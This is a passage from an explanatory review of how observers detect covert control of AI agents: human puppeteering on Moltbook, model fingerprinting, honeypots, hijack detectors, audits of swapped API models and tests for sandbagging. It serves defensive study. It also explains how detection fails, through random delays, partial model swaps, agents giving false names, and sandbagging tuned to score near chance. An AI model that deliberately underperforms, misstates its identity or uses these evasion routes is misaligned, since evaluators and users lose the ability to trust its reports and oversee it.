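Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active Moltbook accounts that were still running in early March. Using a threshold of 0.7, they classified 99 of them as irregular. The accounts were plainly automated, since most paused less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Yet by Li's reasoning, we would suspect that humans directed many of them, because they worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them.

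Bursts of comments raise the CV even when the agent's schedule is perfectly regular. If an agent wakes every four hours and leaves three comments within a few seconds, two of every three gaps are close to zero and the third is about four hours, so the CV is about 1.4. With ten comments per wake-up, it is about 3.

The comparison with Li is not exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues appear to have combined posts and comments. Li's later version ignored gaps under one second and used only posts, because agents often comment in reaction to others. This avoids most bursts but doesn't account for skipped wake-ups, closed laptops or outages.

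Replying to Li in *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that posting on the exact hour or half hour, day and night for a week, is good evidence of automation, but denies that irregular posting proves a human wrote the posts. An agent may wake early because somebody mentioned it, retry after the site rejects a request, or stop because its owner has run out of paid model usage. The model may matter too, since *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that web agents from different companies differ in how evenly they space their requests.

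Lewis looked instead for gaps between comments that were too short for a person. An agent called eudaemon_0 published two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. It left 6,224 comments over eleven days, and 48% of the gaps between them were under five seconds. No person could type that fast. Like MJ Rathbun's steady rhythm, these patterns show that software did the posting, but a person could still have told the agent what to argue. Lewis therefore goes too far in concluding that they rule out human puppeteering.

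The two methods seem to disagree about one important account. Li traced the consciousness theme to an irregular account whose post discussed error correction in several fields, and considered such sophisticated writing more consistent with a careful human author. The description closely matches "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent named Dominus that Lewis cites. If it is the same post, software was operating the account despite its irregular posting, because the account also published long comments less than half a second apart that night. Neither measurement can show whether Dominus's owner suggested the topic.

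An owner's influence may be easier to detect in what an agent writes than in when it posts. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared 43 features of their text, covering topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owners had not written a public description for them. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up their owners' habits from everyday conversations and files. Some of the resemblance could instead come from owners posting through their agents. In either case, a timing measure might miss the owner's influence.

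Judging authorship from text also has problems. In *Humans on Moltbook*, propensitylabs estimated that people had written two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts, based mainly on a language model's judgment of writing style. The group acknowledged that a person could have had an AI write a post and then published it, or given an agent very specific instructions. The estimate wasn't checked against posts known to be written by people, so it can't confirm Li's figures, even where both point toward heavy human involvement.

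Other researchers have since drawn more limited conclusions from timing. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 202,213 Moltbook posts from April and May and found that one account averaged a post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. They treated such volumes as evidence of automation, but did not try to classify accounts as bots or people, and noted that they could not verify that every account was non-human.

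### Comparing posts with the schedule

The coefficient of variation (CV) leaves out the most useful information about a heartbeat, which is when it occurs. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time has a CV of 0.95, but all the gaps between its posts are close to multiples of four hours. An observer who knows the schedule can check each post against it. If the agent always finishes within five minutes of waking, its scheduled posts fall in windows that cover about 2% of the day. A post that a person orders at a random moment has about a 98% chance of falling outside those windows.

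This test can pick out individual posts, whereas a CV only describes the whole account. A post outside the windows may not have been prompted by a human, because a mention or a failed request can also wake an agent. The firm or person running the harness can usually check its logs to see whether a timer, another user's message or the owner's message started that run. Someone reading Moltbook has to infer the schedule from the posts and guess what triggered any that fall outside it.

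A controlled experiment could measure how well either approach works. Li proposes one in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. They could run identical agents on the same schedule, dictate some posts at random moments and others through the agents' instruction files, and count how many of each the test detects. The test should detect most of the posts dictated at random moments, but it cannot detect those dictated through instruction files, because an owner who edits the file between wake-ups changes what the agent posts without changing when it posts.

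## Do an agent's actions show what is driving it?

An agent's posting times are a small part of its behavior. It also opens pages, types into forms and calls tools, and models differ in how they do these things. One might scroll to the bottom of a page before clicking anything, while another goes straight to the search box. An observer with recordings of known models can train a classifier on these habits to identify which model is running an unfamiliar agent.

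### Turning clicks into a fingerprint

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested this on agents that browse the web. They added a small script to each page to log every click, scroll, keystroke and page change with a millisecond timestamp. They assumed the site had already detected that the visitor was an agent, which is a separate problem.

They computed 41 features from each visit. Some describe timing, such as the delay before the first action, the average gap between clicks, and whether the agent slows down in the second half of the visit. Others describe the actions themselves, such as how far down the page the agent scrolls, how widely it spreads its clicks across the screen, and how often it presses keys like Enter and Backspace instead of typing characters.

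Fourteen models attempted the same four sets of tasks in the same harness. Two sets involved answering questions from Wikipedia and two involved shopping on Amazon. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

XGBoost's highest F1 was 97%, for Qwen3.5-27B on one of the Wikipedia sets, slightly above the 96% in the paper's summary. Its lowest was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. The average across models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks. Guessing among the 14 models would give about 7%.

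A model's ability did not explain how easy it was to recognize. On one Wikipedia set, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3%. Yet the classifier recognized the small model more reliably, with an F1 of 90% compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A short visit reveals little about what is driving an agent. The average F1 was only 27% after 10 recorded events, but it rose to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for complete visits.

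The classifier relied most on timing features, so it might have been detecting differences between servers as well as between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran most of the open models on their own machines and reached the commercial ones over the internet, which could affect the gaps between actions. To check, they ran three open models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program and tested on data from the other still scored about 83%, and about 70% without timing features. Guessing would give 33%. They did not vary the hardware or its location, so moving an agent to another data center might still change its fingerprint.

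When the researchers inserted random delays between actions, the classifier's performance dropped sharply. Retraining it on delayed visits restored most of the loss, because it learned to rely more on what the agents did. Telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure also lowered performance. In a test with four models, the average F1 fell from 92% to 44%, then rose to 96% after retraining. In both cases the researchers knew what had changed and could produce labeled examples of it, whereas a website owner would first have to notice an unknown disguise.

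### A change of harness or task

A classifier trained on one harness did little or no better than guessing on another. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and a second harness. The average F1 was between 0.80 and 0.83 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same harness, but between 0.10 and 0.21 when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Guessing gives 0.17. Training on visits from both harnesses raised the average to between 0.74 and 0.81 on each harness.

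Accuracy also depended on the task. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other scored between 41% and 50%. When it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, it scored below 30%. Training on both sets of tasks from the same site restored most of the accuracy, so an observer needs recordings that cover the site's usual tasks and the harnesses its visitors use.

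An agent's fingerprint may therefore stop matching after a harness update or a switch to a new kind of job, even though the model hasn't changed. A second copy of the agent is again the best reference.

A classifier trained on 14 models will label a fifteenth as one of those 14. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore tested whether their classifier could recognize that a model was unfamiliar. They left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier separated that model's visits from those of the known models. Most AUCs were above 0.60, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. But Seed-2.0-Lite, which was on average the easiest model to identify when the classifier was trained on it, scored below 0.5, worse than chance, on three of the four sets of tasks. A distinctive model can therefore look like a familiar one to a classifier that wasn't trained on it. This is a serious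 weakness for detecting covert control, because a controller may well be using a model that the observer has no recordings of.

### Setting tasks that bring out differences

An observer who only records visits to a website has to wait for an agent to do something revealing. In active fingerprinting, the observer instead sets a task on which different models are likely to behave differently.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines what is driving an agent by studying how it recovers from errors. An auditor asks the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool call. Models split text into pieces in different ways, so some strings are easy for one model to copy and hard for another. If the copy is malformed, the tool rejects it and the harness passes the error message back to the model, which tries again. Llama-3-8B often cut the text short and kept failing, while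 the larger Llama-3-70B more often rewrote the troublesome character in a form the tool could accept.

AgentTrace records the first result and then the order of the repairs. Using earlier runs of each candidate model, it estimates the probability of each repair given the one before it. It then gives each candidate M a score:

score(M) = Σ log P(trace | M) / max(1, number of repairs).

The sum covers all the strings the auditor has tried, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. This extends the likelihood comparison from two possibilities to several. Dividing by the number of repairs stops one long series of failures from outweighing everything else.

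With six candidates, AgentTrace identified the right model 65.2% of the time using one string, 92.8% using ten, and 96.0% using 50. Using the first result alone gave 66.8% accuracy and could not separate two Llama models or two Qwen models that split text in the same way. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order gave 77.0%. All the substitute models were told to claim to be GPT-4o, which reduced the accuracy of a writing-style test to 29.6%.

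The method requires an observer who can give the agent instructions and see its tool calls. Zhao and colleagues also kept the harness, tools and error messages fixed, so they did not test the change that caused Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier to fail. All six models they tested date from 2024. Newer models may copy such strings correctly on the first attempt, leaving no repairs to compare.

A company under attack by an AI agent can design what the agent finds, even though it cannot give the agent instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built three honeypots, decoy systems that let defenders study attackers. Each offered credentials that looked valuable, but a visitor first had to name the model it was running on. Two also required the visitor to write something, such as a risk assessment or a note for a control room. The researchers compared how often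 short sequences of characters appeared in this writing and in samples from known models.

The researchers tested 15 models in several harnesses on seven kinds of attack. Two decoys collected both the model names that agents declared and samples of their writing. On these decoys, a classifier identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs, even when the harness or the kind of attack was new to it. Most of this success came from agents giving their real names. Declared names alone were right in 84% to 90% of runs, once the researchers had discarded placeholders and retired models that agents often named by habit. Writing alone was right in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with the 7% expected from guessing.

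When six models were told to give a false name, they did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing barely changed, from 81% to 77%. Using the declared name only when the defender has writing samples for that model raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%, but this worked because the researchers had chosen false names for which they held no samples. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the main test, because this test used only six of the models and one kind of attack.

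Pasquini and colleagues used a fourth decoy to identify the harness, mostly from behavior the model does not control. Some harnesses mask passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, and each has its own time limit for slow commands. Some run several tool calls at once, while others run them one after another. The researchers identified the right harness among four in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its effects are hard to separate from the model's.

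### Noticing a takeover

If an outsider takes over a working agent, its model and harness usually stay the same, so a fingerprint of either will still match. The firm running the agent has to look for a change in the agent's behavior instead. An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like, scores how far a new run departs from them, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a detector of this kind. It learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step from the earlier ones, using the text of each step, the tools called, any errors and the time taken. The difference between prediction and reality is the surprise at that step. One odd step may mean nothing, so the detector keeps a running total:

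S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ).

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t compared with healthy runs, and κ is subtracted at each step to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4. If every step has a surprise of 1.5, the total grows by 1 each time and the alarm sounds at the fifth step. A single step with a surprise of 3 raises the total to only 2.5, and it falls back to zero after five steps with a surprise of 0.

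Dubey's detector caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones. The failures were mostly errors Dubey introduced on purpose, such as repeated actions and corrupted tool results. None was a hijacking, but the method would depend on a baseline in the same way if it were used to detect one. When Dubey calibrated the detector on one model and used it on another, its AUC was 0.53 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUC to 0.89. A simple program that recalculated each agent's stated total from its tool results did better than the statistics, catching 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

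*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) looks for malicious behavior in the order and meaning of tool calls. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent normally looks up a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, so choosing the department first breaks the usual order. A second check looks for actions that follow the usual order but don't make sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. The method's F1 was 0.93 in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in corporate purchasing.

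About half of the test cases were abnormal, so an F1 of 0.93 could mean that the detector catches 93% of abnormal runs and falsely flags 7% of normal ones. If 2% of runs were abnormal, only about 21% of the runs it flagged would actually be abnormal.

It is unclear whether a detector needs to read the contents of tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) found that a classifier using tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's input had an AUC of only 0.64. Adding a numerical summary of the text raised it above 0.89. But in the main dataset, all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal sessions came from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize a model, which Lugoloobi and colleagues showed is often possible.

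Zavrak did find another shortcut. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the detector without the text had an AUC of 0.90 instead of 0.64, apparently because it had learned which tools belonged to which task.

### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

The most thorough test of such detectors is in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026). They found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven earlier evaluations, although real hijackings are probably much rarer. They then tested several detectors on two collections of recorded sessions, AgentDrift and AgentDojo, and calculated what their precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

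| Detector | Sessions | Hijackings caught | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behavior | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
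| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |

The first detector had an AUC of 0.88, but in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings, it would raise about 203 alerts, of which only 15 would be correct. Its precision was about 12% when the innocent sessions were all routine and 4% when they were all difficult cases.

New tools also made detection less accurate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector that uses the sequence of calls, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.67 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Its training had not covered unfamiliar tools. Hiding some names at random during training prevented much of the damage, but the AUC still fell to 0.79.

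Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One had scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. As with the earthquake tweets in bot detection, the detectors had learned shortcuts. Almost every successful attack in AgentDojo contained one of five fixed phrases, and no normal session did.

Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It is not trained on either collection. It reached an AUC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo with either model, though Meta had previously tested it on that collection. This method is closer to reviewing what the agent did than to measuring statistical patterns in its behavior, and it requires the user's request, which an outside observer seldom has.

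### Attackers who know the detector

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, and only one, for a detector called Praetor, included attackers who adapted to the detector. Their own tests did not include adaptive attackers either, but they did alter one simple property of the sessions that an attacker can control. On AgentDrift, this reduced the share of hijackings caught from 77% to 3% for the first detector in the table and from 68% to zero for the second. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked, so these results show how fragile the detectors are but not how often a real attacker would escape detection.

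*AttriGuard* (2026) tested a defense of the same name, which tries to establish what caused each tool call, against attackers who adapted to it. In a sample of 61 cases from AgentDojo, the adaptive attacks succeeded in four cases (6.56%) against an agent using Gemini and six (9.84%) against one using Llama. Several other defenses that had worked against fixed attacks did much worse once the attackers adapted. The results suggest that looking for the cause of an action may be more robust than looking for unusual patterns, but 61 cases are too few to establish how much more.

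### Whose instructions?

A fingerprint can directly show whether an agent's model has been secretly swapped, at least if the observer has good recordings of the declared model. Tests on the text a provider returns, covered in the next section, can do the same without a record of the agent's actions. Knowing the model and harness is much less useful for detecting a person who is secretly directing the agent, because the same model in the same harness can follow either published or secret instructions.

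In an early deployment of their decoys, Pasquini and colleagues recorded an attacking agent and identified it as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Knowing this could help a defender connect the attack with later ones or choose a suitable defense. It does little to identify the attacker, because many people could run the same model and harness.

Instructions do affect an agent's actions. The fixed browsing procedure changed the agents' behavior enough to make Lugoloobi and colleagues' original classifier less accurate. An observer with examples of an agent working with and without a particular secret instruction could try to train a classifier to detect that instruction. None of the three fingerprinting studies tried this, and an observer would rarely know which instruction to look for.

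An alarm from an anomaly detector is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an outsider has taken over the agent or that the user has asked for something new. AlignmentCheck can sometimes tell these apart because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request. But if an operator has secretly told a shopping agent to favor one vendor, and the agent buys a suitable product from that vendor, the purchase still serves the user's request, so the comparison would give no reason to flag it.

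## Can users tell when the model has been swapped?

Most companies that build agents don't run the language model themselves. They pay a provider for a particular model and send each request to it over the internet through the provider's API (application programming interface). The provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or by quantizing the model the company paid for, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16.

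An observer can know the baseline better for model swapping than for the other four kinds of covert control. If the model is open-weight, like Meta's Llama, a customer with suitable hardware can download it and run a reference copy. They can then send the same prompts to the copy and to the service, as often as their budget allows.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Even an honest service will rarely return the same text as the reference copy, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers from each source. Their test calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

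MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are completions from the reference copy, y and y′ are completions from the service, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two completions are. The best k that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions at which two completions have the same character or token. If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, completions are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

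Suppose a customer asks four times for a three-letter animal. The reference copy answers cat, cat, cat and bat, and the service answers dog, dog, dog and hog. Let the similarity k of two answers be the share of letters that match. Within each set, three of the six pairs match completely and three match in two letters out of three, so the average similarity is 5/6. No letters match between the sets, so the MMD is 5/6 + 5/6 − 0, or about 1.67.

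A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce an MMD this large. It pools the eight answers, splits them into two sets of four in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD for each split. Of the 70 splits, only the original and the same split with the two sets swapped reach 1.67, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues collected ten completions of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts, or 250 completions from each source. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power (true positive rate) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text later. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power for every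 pair outside the Llama family, and 75% for the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost a dollar or less. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference copies. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. With a false positive rate of 1%, even one flag would be unlikely by chance alone.

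Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version also gave less varied answers than the original, which a different randomness setting could explain as easily as different weights.

### One answer per prompt

A dishonest provider may notice a test that repeats the same prompt ten times, and could answer those requests with the real model while giving everyone else the substitute. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once. They take the prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, so the audit resembles ordinary traffic.

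For each prompt, the reference copy generates 100 answers on the auditor's own machine. The auditor gives all 101 answers a score, based on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each token was. The service's answer then gets a rank:

r = (number of reference answers with lower scores + U × number of ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

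If the service runs the declared model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference model's answers and is equally likely to take any rank among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce tokens that are less likely under the reference model, so its ranks bunch toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

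Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts with answers of up to 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from 0 to 100%, then averaged the statistical power over that range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 5%.

| Secret change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (Mistral 7B) | 89–90% | 77–80% |
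| 4-bit weights, Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% |
| 4-bit weights, Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% |
| 4-bit weights, Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% |
| 8-bit weights, Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 16% |
| 8-bit weights, Mistral 7B | 5% | 9% |
| 8-bit weights, Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the most relevant to covert control because it involves hidden instructions rather than a cheaper model. But those instructions were blunt and changed the answers to ordinary questions. An instruction to recommend one vendor might change only the answers to questions about vendors.

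### Light changes and partial swaps

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests on text alone cannot catch a determined provider. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they applied the MMD test to a smaller model, the test's power was below 20%, and usually near 5%, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median over several models and alterations, so it can hide weak results like these.

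Cai and colleagues also tested larger models, and the MMD test worked better on them. But when they replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from its 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, which means it flagged the dishonest service no more often than it would flag an honest one.

A partial swap is so effective at avoiding detection because diverting a share q of requests shrinks the MMD to q² times its value for a complete swap. The same square appeared in the earlier calculation for diluted control. If a provider diverts 20% of requests, only 4% of the distance remains. In the animal example, the expected distance would drop from 1.67 to 0.07.

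### Honest providers also differ

False alarms are the other serious objection. Cai and colleagues turned off randomness and sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. Rounding varies with the software and hardware used, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware with the same settings, changing only the program that serves the model. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of school math problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the program. Most differences were much smaller. The experiment used no randomness, so it doesn't give a false positive rate for the MMD or rank test, but it does show that a drop in quality is poor evidence of a swap.

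The string comparison in the MMD test can also react to trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that the test flagged one provider's Mistral model 100% of the time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced this to 21%. When they ran the same Llama model on two kinds of graphics chip, the MMD test flagged a difference 14% of the time, above the intended 5%. The rank test flagged one 9% of the time.

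An auditor can allow for such differences by treating several versions of the declared model as honest, as Gao and colleagues did with two. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 16 to 19 versions that differed in randomness settings, repetition penalties, default instructions and precision, and set each test's threshold high enough to accept all of them. With these thresholds and 200 requests, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a service that diverted 10% of its traffic.

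Their own method, API-TAIL, is designed to distinguish partial swaps from honest variation. A changed setting makes all the answers slightly more or less typical of the declared model, whereas a partial swap adds a few very untypical answers. API-TAIL first adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. With 200 requests, 10% of them diverted to another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues judged honest from documentation and a short check.

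API-TAIL still missed some substitutes. With long answers, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform. With short answers, it rarely flagged 4-bit versions, partly because the list of honest versions included some quantized ones. One provider openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

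The number of providers that look dishonest depends heavily on which differences an auditor accepts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) identify models by asking them for random numbers or strings, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. When they compared providers that advertised the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. A customer who wants identical outputs would count all 14 as problems, but one who only wants the right model might count none.

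### Sharing the random seed

An auditor can learn much more if the provider reveals the seed it used, which is the starting value that determines a computer's random numbers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the seed to check a service's output token by token.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. In a common sampling method, the software then adds random noise g, multiplied by a temperature T that controls how random the output is, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who has the same weights, settings and seed can repeat the calculation. If the verifier would have picked token v and the service returned token c, the difference is

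δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

When the verifier and the service pick the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the verifier's total is 5.3 for "blue", 5.2 for "gray" and 2.0 for "green". If the service returned "gray", δ is 0.1, which a rounding error could explain. If it returned "green", δ is 3.3, which rounding could hardly explain. The verifier caps very large values and averages δ over many tokens.

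More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, so deviations stood out. DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory, a much subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test DiFR against the MMD or rank test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the rank test missed many 4-bit substitutions even with up to 3,000 tokens from the service, and the MMD test used up to 12,500. The clearest comparison is with a simpler statistic that ignores the seed and measures how surprising the returned tokens are. That statistic needed about five to ten times as much text as DiFR to detect some changes, such as quantization. When the researchers adjusted the altered model to fool the simpler statistic, the statistic did little better than guessing, while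 DiFR still worked.

With DiFR, a few hundred tokens can be enough to judge a single long answer. This should help detect partial swaps, because the auditor can look for individual answers that fail rather than for a small shift in the average.

DiFR requires more cooperation from the provider than the other tests do. The provider has to let customers set the seed for each request, and it has to disclose exactly how its software turns scores and noise into tokens. The verifier also needs the weights, so outside customers can check only open-weight models, though a company can check its own service for a closed one. If the customer sets the temperature to zero, there is no random noise, so no seed needs to be shared. Customers can already do this with many services, but a provider could run the declared model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

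Legitimate differences in serving software can complicate the comparison. For one model, a different serving program produced deviations about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from their main baseline and say users must decide which differences to accept.

### Closed models and resellers

Nobody outside OpenAI can run a reference copy of GPT-5, but a customer who buys access through a reseller can use the developer's official API as the reference instead. *KBF* (2026) does this by comparing the two services' responses at the edge of the knowledge of the model the reseller claims to provide. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and it flagged none of the 16 controls in which the model had not been swapped. With only 16 controls,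 the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap matched 11 of them to a model other than the one advertised. In a separate check where the true model was known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of swaps. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints and missed 18.67% of swaps.

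The fingerprints are less reliable for identifying which model an endpoint runs than for showing that it doesn't match the advertised one. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their accuracy on a hard math competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small would probably have done far worse. As with fingerprints from web actions, the classifier has to choose from a fixed set of models, so these endpoints may have run some other strong model outside that set.

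All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had fingerprints that matched the advertised model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

### What a positive result means

A positive result from the MMD or rank test means the service's output distribution differs from the reference. The cause could be a cheaper model, compression, an update, a changed default, a hidden instruction or a missing space. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Comparing the service with a correct copy could have caught the bug, but the result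 would have looked the same if someone had caused the fault on purpose.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a difference by comparing the service with a reference for each likely explanation. If the service differs from the full-precision model but not from a 4-bit copy, compression is a plausible explanation, provided the test had enough power to detect a difference between the service and the copy. The auditor cannot infer intent from the outputs, because a provider that compresses a model to cheat its customers returns the same text as one that forgets to mention the compression.

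## Can answer patterns expose sandbagging?

A customer who suspects a model swap can compare the service with a reference copy, but an evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually has no copy of the model that is known to be performing at its full ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is underperformance relative to an ability that may be unknown. If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack or it may be hiding that it can. The evaluator has to look in the answers for signs that distinguish the two.

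### Scoring below chance

Clinical neuropsychologists have a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss or deafness. One test they use is the forced-choice test, in which the person has to pick an answer to every question, even if it is a guess. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score close to chance, while someone who deliberately avoids the right answers can score well below it.

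*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in 1,000 attempts.

The same reasoning applies to a model that answers 100 questions with four options each. If it guesses, it will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. The probability of k or fewer correct answers is

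P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(100−i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 100. This gives 3.8% for a score of 17 or less, 1.1% for 15 or less, and about 1 in 7,000 for 10 or less.

Suppose the model can correctly answer 60 of the questions and would have to guess on the other 40. If it answers as well as it can, it will score about 70. If it deliberately gets all 60 wrong, it will score about 10, and the test will catch it. But if it gets only 45 of them wrong, it will score about 25, the same as if it had guessed on every question. Its expected score falls to 17 only when it gets about 53 of the 60 wrong. The test therefore catches only a sandbagger that scores well below chance, and asking more questions does not help against one whose expected score is at chance or above.

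A score below chance can also have an innocent cause. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends the binomial threshold for hearing tests, but notes that it picks up technical and procedural errors as well as faking. In a test of a language model, a misaligned answer key could also produce a score below chance.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which forced-choice tests detected 40% to 60% of people who were faking and correctly cleared about 95% of genuine cases. Most of the fakers who went undetected had guessed how the tests worked. Between 45% and 50% of fakers mixed right and wrong answers to score near chance.

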